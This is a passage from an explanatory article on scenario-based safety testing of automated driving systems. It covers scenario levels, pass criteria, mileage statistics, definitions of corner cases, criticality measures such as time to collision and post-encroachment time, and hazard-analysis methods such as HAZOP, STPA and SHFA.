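# Expert-specified scenarios and the search for rare failures in automated driving

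## How automated driving is tested with scenarios

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle, such as a robotaxi, without a human driver. Before release, developers need to know how the system will behave in situations that may come up once in many millions of miles. In scenario-based testing, a tester specifies a road, some other road users and what each of them does, then lets the system drive through the scenario, usually in a simulator. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, date the field's turn towards this method to 2017. Until then developers had relied mostly on long road trials, a practice carried over from testing driver-assistance features such as automatic emergency braking. In 2019 the German research project PEGASUS turned scenario-based testing into a standard method.

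### The parts of a driving system

Most driving systems divide the work into four parts. Perception software uses camera images, radar echoes and laser range measurements (lidar) to identify what is around the vehicle, such as a lorry 40 metres ahead or a lane marking to the left. Prediction software estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning software picks a path and a speed. Control software turns the path into steering, throttle and braking. Some newer systems use one neural network for several of these jobs, but the four names are still useful for describing where a failure began.

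An error in one part of an automated driving system does not always cause harm. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, gives the example of sudden glare that makes the camera software miss the vehicle in front for a single image. Tracking software, which carries objects over from earlier images, will very likely compensate. If it does not, the automated vehicle may fail to brake in time, but nobody gets hurt unless the vehicle in front is close. A crash of this kind therefore requires both a triggering condition (the glare) and a dangerous traffic situation (the short distance), so a tester who wants to see one has to arrange both.

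Developers also limit where and when the system may drive. Its operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of roads, weather, speeds, times of day and other conditions they designed it for. An ODD might be a particular motorway near Stockholm in sunny weather, or the streets of Phoenix. This makes testing more tractable, because developers don't have to test a Phoenix robotaxi in a blizzard. But the limits of an ODD can be unclear. It also covers other people's behaviour, since a driving system ought to cope with some bad driving, and Zhang and colleagues know of no method that defines an ODD completely. If a robotaxi hits a car that was reversing down a slip road, its developers and their critics may well disagree about whether the ODD included that.

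Tests take place in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. Simulation is cheap and safe, and it can repeat a run exactly or run thousands of variants overnight. Some simulators generate artificial camera and lidar data to test the whole system, while others give the planning software a ready-made list of objects and so leave perception untested. With either kind, an apparent failure may come from a flaw in the simulator. Closed-track tests use a real vehicle with real sensors and brakes, and dummies, soft targets or hired drivers stand in for other road users. Each run takes time to set up, so testers do far fewer than in simulation. Public roads include situations no tester would have thought of, but the tester does not choose what happens, and the other road users have not agreed to take part.

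### One cut-in, written three ways

A scene is a snapshot of the road, the weather, and all road users and their positions. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that lead from one to the next. Testers call the vehicle driven by the system under test the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from other traffic. PEGASUS sorted the contents of a scenario into six layers: the road, signs and other infrastructure, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, the environment (weather, wind, temperature), and digital information such as maps and radio messages.

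Testers write scenarios at three levels of detail, the most common classification in the surveys that Zhou and colleagues reviewed. The example here is a car that cuts in on a motorway, and its numbers are only illustrative.

| Level | What the tester writes |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario | On a dry motorway, a car in the next lane moves into the ego vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. |
| Logical scenario | Ego speed 80–130 km/h; other car's speed 60–120 km/h; gap as it crosses the lane marking 5–60 m; duration of the lane change 2–6 s. |
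| Concrete scenario | Ego speed 110 km/h; other car's speed 85 km/h; gap 20 m; lane change 3 s. |

A functional scenario is written in ordinary language, so experts from different fields can discuss it. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. It may also include probabilities, or conditions that link parameters, such as lower speeds in heavy rain. A concrete scenario gives every parameter a single value, which makes it specific enough to run. A last step converts it into a file for a simulator or instructions for a test track.

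Zhang and colleagues assume that a logical scenario always covers less than the functional scenario it came from, since nobody can list every relevant parameter when turning words into numbers. The logical scenario in the table has no parameter for a driver who starts to change lanes, hesitates and swerves back, although the sentence in the first row arguably includes this case. A computer that tries out values for the four parameters will therefore never produce it.

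Even the reduced version is large. If a tester divides each of the four ranges into ten steps, the result is 10,000 concrete scenarios. With ten parameters, it is ten billion. A person or a program has to choose which ones to run.

### What counts as passing

A run produces a recording of positions and speeds. To turn it into a verdict, the tester needs a pass criterion, a rule that decides whether the run counts as safe or as a failure. (Software testers call such a rule an oracle.)

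The obvious rule is that the ego vehicle must not hit anything. In the concrete cut-in above, the ego vehicle is closing on the other car at 25 km/h, or about 7 metres per second, so they would collide in just under three seconds if neither driver did anything. If the system takes one second to respond, the gap shrinks to 13 metres and the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls to 1.9 seconds. The ego vehicle then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not an emergency stop, and matches the other car's speed with 5 metres to spare. The run passes because there was no contact. It would fail if the tester also required that the time to collision never drop below two seconds.

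Neither rule is enough on its own. A vehicle that never leaves its parking space satisfies "no contact". The same rule would also fail a system for a collision that no driver could avoid, such as when the other car pulls in 5 metres ahead at 60 km/h while the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h. Testers therefore combine rules about contact, distance, harsh braking, traffic law and progress towards the destination, and they try to exclude runs in which no driver could have avoided a collision. Because the number of failures depends on the pass criterion, a failure count is hard to interpret without it.

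### Why testers do not simply drive and wait

Testers use artificial scenarios because the worst crashes are rare per mile. This makes it hard to judge automated vehicles by putting them on the road, counting their crashes and comparing the result with human drivers.

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a failure, and let *F* be the true failure rate per mile. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which is about e^(−*Fn*) when *F* is small. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of *F* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−*Fn*) = 0.05 gives *Fn* ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/*n*.

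In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to American figures. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse, a driverless fleet would have to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a single death. That would take 100 vehicles 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. If the fleet did have fatal crashes, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years with the same 100 vehicles. Google's whole fleet at the time was 55 vehicles, which had driven 1.3 million miles.

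Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, has now driven nearly the distance that Kalra and Paddock treated as out of reach for the fleets of their day. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The death rate on American roads was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, so their calculation now gives a required distance of 272 million miles.

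The argument against driving and waiting for crashes is now much weaker for crashes that happen often enough. By Waymo's own comparisons, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 3 crashes where 58 would be expected. An independent study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo against 4.06 for humans, over roughly 50 million miles.

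The 3/*n* rule applies only when there have been no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), a local news article, describes a fatal crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and was struck by another car, whose driver fled. Few people would blame the robotaxi, but the human statistics also include vehicles that were not at fault. The article counts crashes only from June 2025 to May 2026, so Waymo's full record may include more deaths. A single death raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, which for Waymo's mileage would be 1.7 per 100 million miles, and increases the distance needed to match the national rate to about 430 million miles. Any further death would raise both figures again. The comparison is rough, since the national figure counts deaths on all kinds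 of road in all weather, and Waymo's cities get almost no snow. Waymo does not claim a result on fatalities, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically significant.

Those 271 million miles were driven by a long series of software releases on several generations of hardware. Waymo pools them, reasonably, because splitting them would leave too few miles in each part. But a developer about to ship a new release wants to know how safe that release is. At the pace of over 4 million miles a week that Waymo gave in an earlier update, the entire fleet would have to run one unchanged version for about 68 weeks, without a death, to reach 272 million miles. The public would be the test subjects throughout that time. Waymo therefore uses other methods to decide whether a release is ready before it goes out, and uses the mileage as a check afterwards.

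Most developers are far below this scale. Scanlon, Kusano and their colleagues at Waymo wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that, as of December 2025, very few companies had driven enough for statistical testing and only Waymo had published enough data for outsiders to check.

Finally, a good overall crash rate is almost no evidence of how safely a fleet handles any one rare situation. If a situation occurs once in 100 million miles, Waymo's vehicles would have met it two or three times by now. If they came through unharmed three times, the same reasoning as before, applied to encounters instead of miles, gives an upper bound of 63% on the chance of failing the next one. A simulator can stage that situation a thousand times in an afternoon, but only if someone has thought of it.

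### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A driving system can crash even when nothing is broken. The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a fault in the code. ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization issued as a full standard after a preliminary version (ISO, 2022), covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses harm from a system that works as built, when the specification left something out or the sensors and algorithms were not good enough for the conditions. The glare in the earlier example falls under this standard.

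The standard sorts the scenarios in a system's ODD by whether they are known to the developers and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

"Known" means known to the people responsible for the system. An odd junction familiar to every motorist in a city still counts as unknown if the developers have never considered it. Testers try to find the unknown, unsafe scenarios in Area 3, and finding one moves it to Area 2. The developers can then change the software, add a sensor or exclude the condition from the ODD, and test again to see whether the hazard has gone.

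*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, by ASAM, an industry body that maintains file formats for driving tests, sets a two-part goal: the system behaves safely in known scenarios, and the likelihood of meeting further unknown and unsafe ones is sufficiently low. Developers can check the first part by running tests, but they have no list of scenarios to test for the second, which concerns situations nobody has described yet. They can track how often new kinds of trouble appear on the road, though this brings back a milder form of the mileage problem.

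Testers can still search for unknown scenarios, and where they look depends on why a scenario is unknown. Following an annex to the preliminary standard, Zhang and colleagues distinguish two reasons: the scenario may contain a factor that nobody had listed, or it may combine listed factors in a way that nobody had tried. Suppose the tester of the motorway cut-in has listed gap, speeds, glare and a wet surface. A program that searches the ranges of these factors has a fair chance of finding an unknown fatal combination of the four. But it will not find a danger such as a mattress sliding off the other car's roof until somebody adds that to the list.

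## What counts as a corner case

Most testers would call the mattress a corner case. Engineers in other fields give the term a geometrical meaning. If a machine has several settings, each with a minimum and a maximum, the permitted combinations form a box. An edge case pushes one setting to its limit, and a corner case pushes several to their limits at once. For example, a loudspeaker might distort only at full volume, with the bass turned up, on a humid day. The motorway cut-in described earlier has four parameters, so its box has 16 corners. One is the unavoidable crash, in which a car doing 60 km/h pulls in 5 metres ahead of an ego vehicle doing 130 km/h. At another corner, the other car is 40 km/h faster than the ego vehicle and takes six seconds to move across, 60 metres ahead, which would pose no danger.

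Driving researchers mostly ignore the geometric distinction between "edge case" and "corner case" and use both terms for almost anything unusual or dangerous on the road. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, describes corner cases first as the highest-risk data, then as unexpected events, and later as situations that driving systems cannot handle properly. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines them as data that "occur infrequently or represent a critical situation" and that are scarce in datasets. A situation can have any one of these properties without the others.

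### Five properties under one name

The table gives an example of each property on its own. "Training data" means the recordings from which a driving system's neural networks learned.

| Property | A situation with only this property |
|---|---|
| Rare in traffic | A lorry carries a wind turbine blade down a main road at walking pace, with a police escort. The developers planned for such convoys and recorded several, and the car waits behind as it should. |
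| Dangerous | The car overtakes a cyclist on a street without a cycle lane. This happens every day, the training data are full of it and the system does it well, but there is always some risk of a collision. |
| Absent from the training data | The car reaches a level crossing with its gates open. The engineers know about level crossings but have no recordings of one. The car drives across normally. |
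| Unforeseen by the designers | Residents of a snowy city put out kitchen chairs to reserve parking spaces. The training data contain hundreds of these chairs, though no engineer ever gave them a thought. The car drives past. |
| Failed by this system | After a software update, the car sits through a green light at an empty junction that earlier versions crossed without trouble. |

The cyclist and level crossing examples come from *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021); the other three are invented. The last example is a failure only if the pass criterion requires the vehicle to make progress as well as stay safe.

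Each property of a corner case requires different evidence. Traffic recordings show how often a situation occurs, and the speeds and distances in them give some idea of how dangerous it is. Developers can search their training data to check whether it includes a situation, such as a level crossing. Finding out whether the designers foresaw a situation requires asking them or reading their documents, and only a test shows whether the system fails in it.

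The loose usage also has a cost in public argument. A developer who calls a crash an edge case implies that the situation was rare and hard to foresee, when all that anyone has shown may be that the system failed. (NHTSA, for its part, has said that emergency scenes are not edge cases.)

For choosing tests, the most useful definition of a corner case is a situation that is rare in ordinary driving and likely to exceed what the system handles well. The second condition is a prediction because the tester picks the scenario before seeing the result. The definition does not require danger, because the same failure can be harmless or serious. In the earlier example of glare, the severity of the missed detection depended on how close the vehicle in front was.

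### Sensor, content and temporal layers

Breitenstein and colleagues wanted software to recognise corner cases, either in the car as they happen or afterwards in large collections of recordings. They sorted corner cases in camera data into five levels, ordered by how hard they should be to detect: pixel, domain, object, scene and scenario. *An Application-Driven Conceptualization of Corner Cases for Perception in Highly Automated Driving* (Heidecker and colleagues, 2021) extended the scheme to radar and lidar. It split the pixel level in two and grouped the resulting six levels into three layers.

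| Layer | Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hardware | The sensor is faulty | Dead pixels in a camera; a broken mirror in a lidar unit |
| Sensor | Physical | The sensor works, but conditions defeat it | Low sun; dirt on the lens; a black car that hardly shows up in lidar data |
| Content | Domain | The surroundings as a whole look different | Heavy snow; a continental car arriving in Britain, where everyone drives on the left |
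| Content | Object | An unfamiliar thing appears | A bear in a residential street |
| Content | Scene | Familiar things appear in an odd place or number | A fallen tree across the road; a demonstration |
| Temporal | Scenario | The pattern shows only over time | A driver ignores a stop sign; a person steps out from behind a parked trailer |

The temporal layer needs to be separate because a single image can look entirely normal. Bogdoll and colleagues give an example of three consecutive images from a junction. In the first, a pedestrian is crossing. In the second, a turning car hides the pedestrian completely, and in the third the pedestrian is visible again. Anyone who saw only the second image would describe an ordinary junction with one car. Bogdoll and colleagues propose a written description that keeps the pedestrian in the scene throughout and changes only the entry for the pedestrian's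 visibility.

At the scenario level, Breitenstein and colleagues further divide cases by danger and by whether the training data contained anything similar. A *risky* scenario is familiar but could end in a collision, like overtaking the cyclist. A *novel* scenario is unfamiliar but harmless, like the open level crossing. An *anomalous* scenario is both unfamiliar and dangerous, like the person behind the trailer. Familiar, harmless scenarios are ordinary driving. The scheme resembles the four areas of ISO 21448, but "known" in the ISO standard means known to the developers, while here it means present in the training data. The kitchen chairs would be known in only one of these senses.

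Some of the classifications are debatable. Breitenstein and colleagues list joining a motorway as a novel scenario with no potential danger, though it can be dangerous at rush hour. They also list a rush-hour traffic jam as an anomaly, because it contains familiar objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object to this kind of labelling. By their account, the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive the car in limited conditions and hand control back to the driver outside them, operate only in traffic jams, so for those systems a jam is the normal case. Driving on the left is likewise unusual only for a system trained on right-hand traffic.

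Schmidt and colleagues therefore define a corner case by the training data alone. Let *x* be a new sensor reading, such as a camera image, *y* its correct label, and *P* the probability distribution of the training data. The reading is a corner case if and only if

*P*(*x*, *y*) ≈ 0.

Corner cases can be divided into two main types. In a semantic corner case, something unfamiliar appears in an otherwise familiar image, such as an aeroplane in a street. In a covariate corner case, the contents are familiar but the whole image looks different, as in fog. Both types are defined relative to the training data, so fog, for example, stops being a corner case once developers add it to that data.

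This means nobody has to judge what is odd, and a computer can apply the definition to millions of images. But it covers only one of the five properties. A purple lorry could qualify even if every system handles it perfectly, and fog stops qualifying even if the car still cannot see in it. The "≈ 0" is also less precise than it looks, because almost any new camera image has a probability near zero if taken pixel by pixel. One of their methods measures how far an image lies from the training images in a neural network's internal representation, so the result depends on the network as well as the data. They also accept that the definition leaves out some risks. A driver should slow down beside parked cars because a child might run out, but an image of parked cars with no child in it is not unusual.

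### The method layer

Heidecker and colleagues added a fourth layer, the method layer, for cases that arise when a machine-learning model reaches its limits. These cases can occur on an ordinary road. For example, one network might miss a pedestrian whose green coat blends into the hedge behind her, while another detects her immediately. Researchers can also cause a network to misread a stop sign by altering a photograph of it in ways too small for a person, even a traffic expert, to notice.

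Bogdoll and colleagues distinguish corner cases that experts describe from those defined by the limits of a method. Experts can describe cases in the first three layers before a particular system exists. People who maintain roads know that storms bring down trees, and camera engineers know what low sun does to an image. Experts can't describe method-layer cases in advance in the same way, because those cases depend on a particular network and may change whenever its developers retrain it.

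Experts who know how the software works can still make good guesses about what will make it fail. If an engineer knows that the tracking program drops an object after two seconds out of sight, she can write a scenario that hides a pedestrian for three. That scenario may well cause a failure, but she has to run the system to find out, and she will not guess every weakness of a network with millions of parameters.

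Programs that search for such weaknesses have the opposite problem. DeepXplore, an early example, automatically creates inputs on which neural networks go wrong, but Bogdoll and colleagues point out that it cannot describe them, so an engineer has to work out what the failing images have in common. Corner cases on the other three layers are much easier to describe, and Bogdoll, Guneshka and Zöllner (2022), in *One Ontology to Rule Them All*, based a machine-readable vocabulary of scenarios on those layers.

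### Time to collision and post-encroachment time

The layers sort situations by type, but testers also need to rank them by danger. For this they use criticality measures, which quantify how close an encounter came to a collision. Two of the most common are measured in seconds.

Time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the closing speed, is the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speed and course. In the earlier cut-in, it was 13 ÷ 7 = 1.9 seconds when the ego vehicle began to brake. If the vehicle behind is no faster than the one in front, the TTC is infinite, even if they are dangerously close. For example, if two cars are both travelling at 30 metres per second with 5 metres between them, the second driver would have almost no time to react if the first one braked.

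Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between one road user leaving a patch of road and another arriving there. If a cyclist clears a car's path 4.2 seconds into a recording and the car reaches the same spot at 5.0 seconds, the PET is 0.8 seconds. In a collision, both are in the same place at the same time, so the PET is zero. For the two cars 5 metres apart, the second car's front bumper reaches each point on the road 5 ÷ 30 = 0.17 seconds after the first car's rear bumper leaves it, so the PET does reflect the danger.

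PET can also miss a near-collision. A driver might brake violently, stop a metre short of a pedestrian, and wait until three seconds after the pedestrian is clear before setting off. The PET is then more than three seconds, which looks safe, even though the TTC just before the driver braked would have been very short.

Whichever measure testers choose, they have to decide which values count as critical, often with a fixed threshold such as a PET of one second. In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this threshold to highD, a dataset of German motorway traffic filmed from drones. For each of 11,649 clips of about seven seconds, they calculated the smallest PET between one chosen vehicle and those around it. It was one second or less in 31.9% of clips with light traffic (three to five vehicles in the scene) and 60.9% of clips with dense traffic (nine or more).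 The threshold would therefore classify most ordinary driving in dense traffic as corner cases.

This is a good argument against using a fixed threshold to decide what is unusual, but a weaker one against using a fixed threshold to decide what is dangerous, because following another car at a gap of 0.3 seconds is dangerous no matter how many drivers do it.

### Corner cases as percentiles

Liu and colleagues propose to rank an encounter against what could plausibly have happened next in the same traffic. Let *H* be the history, which in their experiments is about one second of recorded movement by all the vehicles in the scene. Many futures could follow from it, some closer to a collision than others. Let *F_H*(*y*) be the share of natural futures in which the smallest PET is *y* seconds or less. A tester requests a percentile *p* between 0 and 1, where higher means more critical, and the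 corresponding PET is

*q_H*(*p*) = *F_H*⁻¹(1 − *p*).

The inverse function *F_H*⁻¹ turns a share back into a number of seconds. A request for *p* = 0.9 therefore means the PET that only the most critical tenth of futures would reach. To use invented numbers, if 10% of the futures of a quiet stretch of traffic have a PET of 0.7 seconds or less, the target there is 0.7 seconds, while on a crowded stretch it might be 0.3 seconds. The highD figures allow the reverse conversion, from seconds to a percentile. If each traffic group is treated as a single history, a PET of one second is at percentile 1 − 0.319 = 0.68 in light traffic and 1 − 0.609 = 0.39 in dense traffic.

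Real traffic shows only one future for each history, so nobody can find *F_H* by counting. Liu and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate it from 9,913 clips. A second network, a diffusion model, then generates the scenario by refining random noise step by step into paths for all the vehicles. During the last 15 of its 50 steps, the program calculates the PET of the unfinished scenario and nudges the paths towards the target.

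The test combined 96 histories, five percentiles from 0.1 to 0.9 and three random starting points, for 1,440 requests in all. In 1,422 of them (98.75%), the finished scenario was within 0.05 of the requested percentile. Two simpler generators that received the percentile as an input but used no nudging came that close in only 16% and 17% of requests. Nudging alone, without giving the network the percentile, did so in 95%.

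The 98.75% is less surprising because the program was guided by the same quantity that Liu and colleagues used to score its results. They also used their own estimate of *F_H* for the scoring, so an error in the estimate would not have lowered the figure. They tested the estimate separately on unseen clips, where its error score was about a third of that of the best conventional statistical method they tried.

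A bigger difficulty is that the highest percentile tested, *p* = 0.9, is not very rare. By definition, one natural future in ten is at least that critical. At 100 km/h a car covers just under 200 metres in seven seconds, so it would meet something this critical about every two kilometres. The situations that worry developers may come up once in millions of miles. A tester could set *p* = 0.999999, but an estimate of *F_H* that far out would be little more than a guess when based on fewer than 10,000 clips.

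The scenarios have also been tried only lightly as tests. Liu and colleagues replaced the chosen vehicle with a simple planner that follows published formulas for keeping its distance and changing lanes. The planner braked hard in 3.1% of the original highD clips, in 4.5% of generated scenarios at *p* = 0.7 and in 12.9% at *p* = 0.9, so requesting *p* = 0.9 did make its task harder. At *p* = 0.9, 14.6% of runs had collisions. In every collision, another vehicle hit the planner from behind, and it could not have braked because it was replaying a fixed path. Few pass criteria would count these collisions as the planner's failure. No complete automated driving system, with its own perception software, has yet been tested on these scenarios.

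All of the data came from motorways. Liu and colleagues repeated the test with time to collision (TTC) for cars following one another in a lane and met 98.6% of requests, so the method does not depend on post-encroachment time (PET). But both versions only change how the vehicles already in a clip move, so a tester who wants a bear on the carriageway or a camera blinded by the sun has to specify it another way.

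## From hazard analysis to ontologies and test suites

Somebody has to think of a hazard, such as a bear on the carriageway, before a tester can include it in a scenario. Under the preliminary version of ISO 21448, developers were to identify the "triggering events" that could lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) notes that developers can then use these events as test scenarios. It also explains that the list is never complete, because nobody can fully specify what perception software should do, except by defining a set of training data, and so nobody can test it completely.

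Experts are the obvious source of failure scenarios, but when asked to name everything that could go wrong, they tend to name whatever went wrong most recently. Safety engineers in other industries faced this problem long before automated driving and developed more systematic ways of questioning experts.

### Guide words

The best-known hazard analysis method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026). A team from several disciplines goes through a plant part by part. For each part, they list the parameters that describe its operation and combine each parameter with a fixed list of guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *other than*. For the flow through a valve, for example, the team has to discuss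 no flow, too much flow and reverse flow. For each deviation, they ask what could cause it, what would follow and what would prevent the harm.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) describes the role of the guide words as stimulating ideas and starting a discussion. The guide words contain no knowledge about valves, but a team using them has to consider reverse flow even if it has never seen it happen.

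The method needs some adaptation for vehicles. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the HAZOP standard has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle and that there is no systematic way to devise them, so the result depends on who devises them. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that the choice of parameters also relies on expert knowledge.

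The largest adaptation for cameras is from 2015. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, treated computer vision as a flow of information that starts at a light source and ends in an algorithm. They divided it into seven "locations": the light sources, the medium (air, fog or water), a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm. They described these with 52 parameters and chose 17 guide words, of which seven were standard and ten dealt with space and time. That made 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each location separately before the group compared notes. Some combinations meant nothing and others had several meanings, and the final list had 947 entries. These are four of them, slightly simplified:

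| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source: intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object: texture | No | The surface is uniform | The software cannot match points between two images |
| Several objects: reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The software takes the mirrored scene for real |
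| Several objects: positions | Spatial periodic | Similar objects stand at regular intervals | The software confuses one with another |

Most camera engineers would have named the first hazard without help. The last is less obvious, although any street with railings has it.

To see whether the entries described real difficulties, Zendel and colleagues used stereo vision, in which software estimates distances by comparing the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task and looked for them in three public datasets. They found the most in KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, but that was only 76 of the 289 (26%). The experts then outlined the affected areas, and six stereo algorithms processed the images. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image. Randomly placed boxes of the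 same size had about the same error rate as the whole image. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel and colleagues, 2017) repeated the exercise with five datasets and nine algorithms and again found that images with listed hazards tended to be difficult.

So the experts were right about which areas were hard. It is less clear whether the guide words helped them find those areas, since no second group searched the images without the checklist. Zendel and colleagues say the combinations led them to interpretations that would otherwise have been hard to find, which is plausible, but they are judging their own method.

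### From "less" to a test

The following example applies *less* to the contrast of a pedestrian. Its numbers are only illustrative. Let *L_p* be the brightness of her clothing in the camera image and *L_b* that of the background. Her contrast is

*C* = (*L_p* − *L_b*) / *L_b*.

If the same light falls on the clothing and the asphalt behind it, their brightness is proportional to reflectance, the share of light that a surface sends back. Against asphalt that reflects 10%, a white coat that reflects 80% has a contrast of 7, and a dark jacket that reflects 8% has a contrast of −0.2.

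*Less* contrast means a value of *C* closer to zero. The team now lists situations where that could happen. Someone will probably suggest dark clothes at night. A white coat in front of a snowbank and a grey raincoat in fog also belong on the list, because *C* depends on the difference between the two surfaces. The consequence is that the pedestrian's outline disappears into the background, and the hazard is that the perception software detects her late or not at all.

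The first answer gives a functional scenario in which a pedestrian in a dark jacket stands in the ego vehicle's lane at night, on a road without street lamps, waiting for a gap to finish crossing. For the logical scenario, the tester might set ranges of 3–80% for the jacket's reflectance, 5–80% for the background's reflectance, and 30–60 km/h for the ego vehicle's speed. A concrete scenario could use 8%, 10% and 50 km/h.

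At 50 km/h, a car covers 14 metres in the second its system takes to respond and another 16 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The system therefore has to detect the pedestrian at least 30 metres away. If the low contrast delays detection until she is 20 metres away, the car is still doing almost 40 km/h when it reaches her, and the run fails the "no contact" criterion. At 30 km/h, the car would need only 14 metres and would stop in time after the same late detection, so the tester has to vary the speed as well as the jacket.

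### Control actions and manoeuvres

Analysts using HAZOP look for deviations in the parts of a system, while those using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start from the commands that pass between the parts. In STPA, they first draw a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to what. For each command, they ask how it could be unsafe: it might be missing, come when it should not, come too early or too late, stop too soon, or go on too long. Finally, they imagine "loss scenarios" in which a command is unsafe in one of these ways and look for the causes.

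Hazard analysis can uncover dangers that arise when nothing is broken. Suppose a remote operator looks at a camera image and tells a stationary robotaxi that it may drive on. A child steps off the pavement while the command is on its way. The operator judged the image correctly, the radio link was as fast as specified, and the car followed the command, but the command was out of date when it arrived. A tester can turn this into a scenario with two parameters, the delay and the moment the child steps out.

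According to *UniSTPA* (2025), ISO 21448 recommends STPA for identifying triggering conditions, and Khastgir and colleagues extended STPA to generate test scenarios for automated driving. *UniSTPA* adapts STPA to end-to-end systems, in which one neural network does most of the driving, so analysts have fewer internal commands to examine.

Zhu (2025), in *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a TU Dortmund doctoral thesis written in cooperation with Volkswagen, finds that STPA is not specific enough at the step that matters most to a tester. There could be countless situations in which a car should brake but receives no braking command. STPA offers little guidance on how to find them, so experts still have to brainstorm. Zhu also considers two older techniques, fault trees and failure mode analysis, but rejects them for this purpose because they organize triggering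 conditions that somebody has already identified.

Her own method, scenario-based hazard and fault analysis (SHFA), starts with an ordinary driving situation. In the thesis's worked example, a car in a city passes two cyclists, the first of whom has paused at the edge of the lane. The analysis has three steps.

1. The experts divide the scene into phases according to what the car should be doing. In the first phase, it should follow its lane and keep its speed. They also list everything relevant in the scene, such as the kerb, the trees, the oncoming vehicles and the cyclist.
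2. They look up how each intended manoeuvre could go wrong in a table based on guide words such as *too late*, *too little* and *falsified* (the car does something else instead). Here, the car could drift out of its lane, change to the left lane or halt, each of which would endanger the traffic around it. The table also suggests a change to the right lane, which they discard because there isn't one.
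3. For each hazardous manoeuvre they fill in a grid. The rows are the things in the scene and the columns are stages of the driving system, from receiving sensor data to acting. In each cell the experts ask whether this thing could disturb this stage and so cause this manoeuvre.

For the unwanted halt, the experts noted in the cell for the lane and the reception of sensor data that a slope can reflect radar waves along several paths and so create a phantom object. In the cyclist's row, they noted that his clothes might have low contrast with the ground, so that the camera detects him too late. Because he is touching a bicycle rack, the software may fail to separate the two or may detect a cyclist facing across the lane. The planning software could also misinterpret a hand gesture as a sign that he is about to return to the middle of the lane. The last two entries show the value of the grid,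 because experts starting from a blank page would be unlikely to think of a cyclist leaning on a bicycle rack.

Zhu tried the method in four workshops in 2022 with 16 developers and test engineers, using ten scenes from 192 minutes of ordinary driving in Hamburg. The thesis reports 122 difficult conditions. The counts for the separate sessions add up to 162, presumably because some groups named the same condition. Each workshop was planned for two and a half hours, so the workshops took about 40 person-hours, or 20 minutes per condition, excluding preparation.

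In the last workshop, six experts analysed one scene with the full method and found 20 conditions. For comparison, they then filled in the grid without any scene and found 43. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the grid. It doesn't prove that the scenes are useless, since the group spent part of the first session learning the method, and the count doesn't measure how good the conditions are.

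### What an ontology holds and what it rules out

In a workshop's written list, one expert may put "dark clothing" and another "poorly visible pedestrian", and a computer cannot match the two even though they mean much the same thing. Zhu therefore gives every condition fixed slots, some of them optional: an environmental factor, its attributes, its behaviour or its interaction with another factor, the time or place, and the part of the driving system the condition is likely to affect. The example becomes "pedestrian / in dark jacket / at night / sense". The last slot is also "sense" when a car brakes hard for a plastic bag floating over the road. The planning software could have chosen a gentler response, but the error began when perception failed to recognise the bag.

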